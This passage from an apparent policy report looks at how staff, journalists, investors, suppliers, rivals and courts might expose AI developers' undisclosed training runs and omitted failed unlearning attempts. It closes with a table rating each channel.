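| Law or program | Who it covers | What they can report | Reward |
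|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 with California's labor law | All employees for violations; some safety staff for dangers | Broken laws, including misleading safety statements; catastrophic dangers | No |
| New York's general law (the RAISE Act adds nothing) | Employees and contractors | Broken laws; serious dangers to the public | No |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors and suppliers, if EU law governs their contracts | Breaches of the AI Act | No |
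| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees, and contractors in the defense bill version | Broken laws, security weaknesses and substantial dangers | No |
| SEC program | Individuals with original information | Violations of securities law | 10% to 30% |

### What a stock market listing would change

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026. Securities fraud law already applied to it, as it did to Theranos, because the law also bars private companies from lying to their investors. A listed company must also publish audited accounts and regular reports, and anyone who bought its shares at a price inflated by a material false statement may be able to sue.

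Outsiders have already learned something about computing from the disclosures. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Analysts can use such a figure to help estimate how many chips a developer will have, but not to determine what it will train on them.

Employees gain the most when a company lists its shares on a stock exchange. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff at listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders, even if they tell only a supervisor. Staff are also more likely to receive an SEC whistleblower award, because a listed company makes many more statements that investors rely on. If the SEC fined a developer $50 million for lying to investors about a model, the engineer who reported it could receive $5 million to $15 million. An SEC rule also bars companies from using confidentiality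 agreements to stop people from contacting the agency.

Short sellers need shares they can borrow and sell, so they can do little until a company lists. After that, they have a strong reason to look for false statements. They could query the released model, interview former employees and compare a developer's chip purchases with its claims, but they could not see its training logs. Anthropic's shareholders would have little power to act on what a short seller found. According to Fortune (2026), a trust elects most of the board, and a single share held for the founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

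A stock market listing would help much less with the omitted unlearning attempts, because they might not be material. US courts treat a fact as material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, they consider both its probability and the size of its effect. If the three failures raised from 1% to 2% the chance that the developer would have to withdraw the virology model, and withdrawing it would cost $1 billion, the expected loss would rise by $10 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so an investor in a company of that size could reasonably ignore the change.

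It is also harder for investors to sue a company for staying silent than for lying. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that investors can't sue under the main antifraud rule over a pure omission, but can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. A shareholder would have to argue that "the model went through one unlearning run" was a half-truth, and a judge might well disagree.

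The later fine-tuning is different because it makes the safety claim false. That claim could be material if, for example, a large customer had bought the model because of it. It would certainly be material if the virology knowledge came back and regulators stopped sales.

Google and Meta have been publicly traded for years, but neither publishes a list of its training runs. Meta's use of pirated books came to light because authors sued for copyright infringement, not because shareholders asked about it.

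### What suppliers and rivals can observe

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which record how many chips a customer has and usually how heavily it uses them. A cloud company would notice 2,000 chips running at full power for a month. It might not know whether they were training a new model or answering customers' questions, because it generally has no right to inspect the work. A fine-tuning run of 2,000 chip-hours would not stand out from ordinary use. If the developer owns its data center, no cloud company would have these records.

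Cloud companies also have reasons to stay quiet about a developer's false statements. They promise confidentiality in their contracts, and a provider that exposed one customer could lose others. Some own part of the developers they supply, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic, so exposing a false statement could lower the value of their investment.

Chip sellers know how much they shipped and to whom, which can help auditors find hardware a developer hasn't declared. A chip company's attempt to verify a customer may have stopped one of the smuggling schemes that US prosecutors described. But once the chips are installed, the seller usually can't tell what they are being used for.

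Data contractors see less of a developer's hardware but more of what the developer is trying to do. A firm that wrote virology questions for a developer would know that someone was testing for that knowledge. If the developer asked for a new set of questions four times in two months, the firm could guess that the first three tests had gone badly, though a careful developer might also want new questions after a success. Contractors depend on repeat orders, as auditors do, so they have a reason to keep such guesses to themselves.

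Rivals have the strongest motive to expose a developer and the skill to recognize odd behavior in its products. Employees of Kimi reportedly traced Cursor's coding model to their own company's model. A company whose model others use can also see suspicious patterns in the questions it receives. In January 2025, for instance, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models.

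In all these cases, one company's model appeared in another's work. A rival has no comparable way to detect training that a developer did on its own model, and no way at all to detect a discarded attempt. Rivals do hire each other's engineers, who may know about past runs, but a company that publicized what a new employee told it would risk a lawsuit. It might also not want anyone to start examining its own training records.

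### What journalists have obtained, and what they would need

Journalists have obtained internal memos, employees' accounts and draft policies from AI companies. In October 2026 somebody leaked an AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company said it would revise the bill. A leak can evidently change a company's plans within days. But most readers would understand little of a leaked training log, which is much harder to judge than a draft bill.

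The press has also reported accusations about training that did not depend on hidden records. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports a former OpenAI researcher's claim that the company broke copyright law when it trained its models. That dispute was largely about what the law allows. A journalist reporting that a developer had secretly trained a model would have to establish that the training happened.

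A reporter investigating the virology model would need more than one employee's word. They would want the log of the four runs, showing when each began, which checkpoint it started from and how it scored. Because a log can be faked, they would also need someone from another team to confirm it independently. The anonymous accusations about Huawei's Pangu models remain unproven partly because nobody has confirmed who wrote them.

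The reporter could then ask the developer specific questions, such as whether a run with a particular name took place on a particular day. If the developer issued a detailed denial, other employees could contradict specific claims in it. A refusal to answer would prove nothing. Theranos, for example, declined to say how many tests it ran on its device, calling the number a trade secret.

A story about the later fine-tuning would be easier to support with outside evidence. If the virology knowledge had returned, scientists could show this by questioning the released model, just as doctors' conflicting test results supported the story about Theranos. A story about the three failures would depend entirely on people and records inside the company.

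Journalists have a strong incentive to publish such a story, and companies find it harder to silence a newspaper than an employee, though they can still threaten its sources. Editors may decide that three failed attempts followed by a success are too routine to interest readers. Still, Heese and colleagues' study of newspaper closures suggests that the possibility of exposure makes other companies more careful, and it may do the same for AI developers.

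### What lawsuits can force out, and how long they take

Discovery can force a developer to hand over logs and test results that no journalist could demand. As the copyright suits showed, it can also produce messages that reveal why a company left something out. A judge can punish a company for destroying evidence after it has begun to expect a lawsuit. Before then, the company can usually delete old checkpoints and logs routinely.

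Getting internal messages through a lawsuit takes years. Authors sued Meta in July 2023, and the messages about pirated books became public about 18 months later. A judge ordered OpenAI to hand over messages about its deleted training data roughly three years after the deletion. In both cases, the people who sued already suspected that the developers had used their books. People would have no reason to sue over a training run they didn't know about.

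Even a person who learned about the failed unlearning attempts might not be able to sue, because it is hard to name anyone harmed by the three discarded checkpoints unless somebody later uses the model to cause an outbreak. Authors, by contrast, could say that a developer had copied their work.

Under US law, shareholders who sue for securities fraud usually cannot obtain the company's records until a judge decides that their complaint is strong enough to proceed. The complaint must contain specific facts that strongly suggest an intent to deceive, so shareholders' lawyers often need a former employee's account to write it.

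In California, only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. A developer that redacts a published safety document must keep the full version for five years, so the attorney general could ask for it. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, this duty covers only information the developer redacted, so it does not cover a failed attempt that nobody wrote into the document.

Evidence uncovered in a lawsuit may never become public. Courts often let companies mark technical records as confidential, and a settlement can end a case before those records appear at a public trial.

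### How the channels compare

The ratings in this table are judgments, based on the cases and laws above, about how likely each channel is to reveal the target within a few years. Nobody has measured these likelihoods. "Small fine-tuning run" means one like the coding team's, on a model the developer later releases.

| Channel | Large undisclosed run | Small fine-tuning run | Omitted failed attempt |
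|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | **Good.** Many people would know, though secrecy and contracts discourage them from speaking. | **Fair.** The team knows about the run but may not know that the company left it out. | **Fair.** Engineers and testers know, but the law may not protect a report about it. |
| Journalists | **Fair.** They have many possible sources and can compare their accounts. | **Poor.** Few people know, and proof requires internal logs. | **Poor.** No outside test can support the story, and editors may find it routine. |
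| Investors and short sellers | **Poor.** Accounts give total spending on chips but not its purpose. | **Poor.** The cost is tiny, and investors care only if the run causes a costly problem. | **Very poor.** It leaves no public trace and may not be material. |
| Suppliers | **Fair.** A cloud company can see heavy use, but it may not know the purpose and has reasons to stay quiet. | **Poor.** The run looks like ordinary activity. | **Poor.** A data contractor might guess from repeated orders but could not prove it. |
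| Rivals | **Poor.** They can't examine a model that the developer never releases. | **Poor.** They can test the released model but have no earlier checkpoint to compare it with. | **Very poor.** The released model contains no trace of the attempt. |
| Courts | **Fair.** A judge can order complete records, but somebody must first have grounds to sue. | **Poor.** Lawyers would find it only if the case already concerned that model. | **Poor.** Few people could show harm, and the developer may have deleted the records. |
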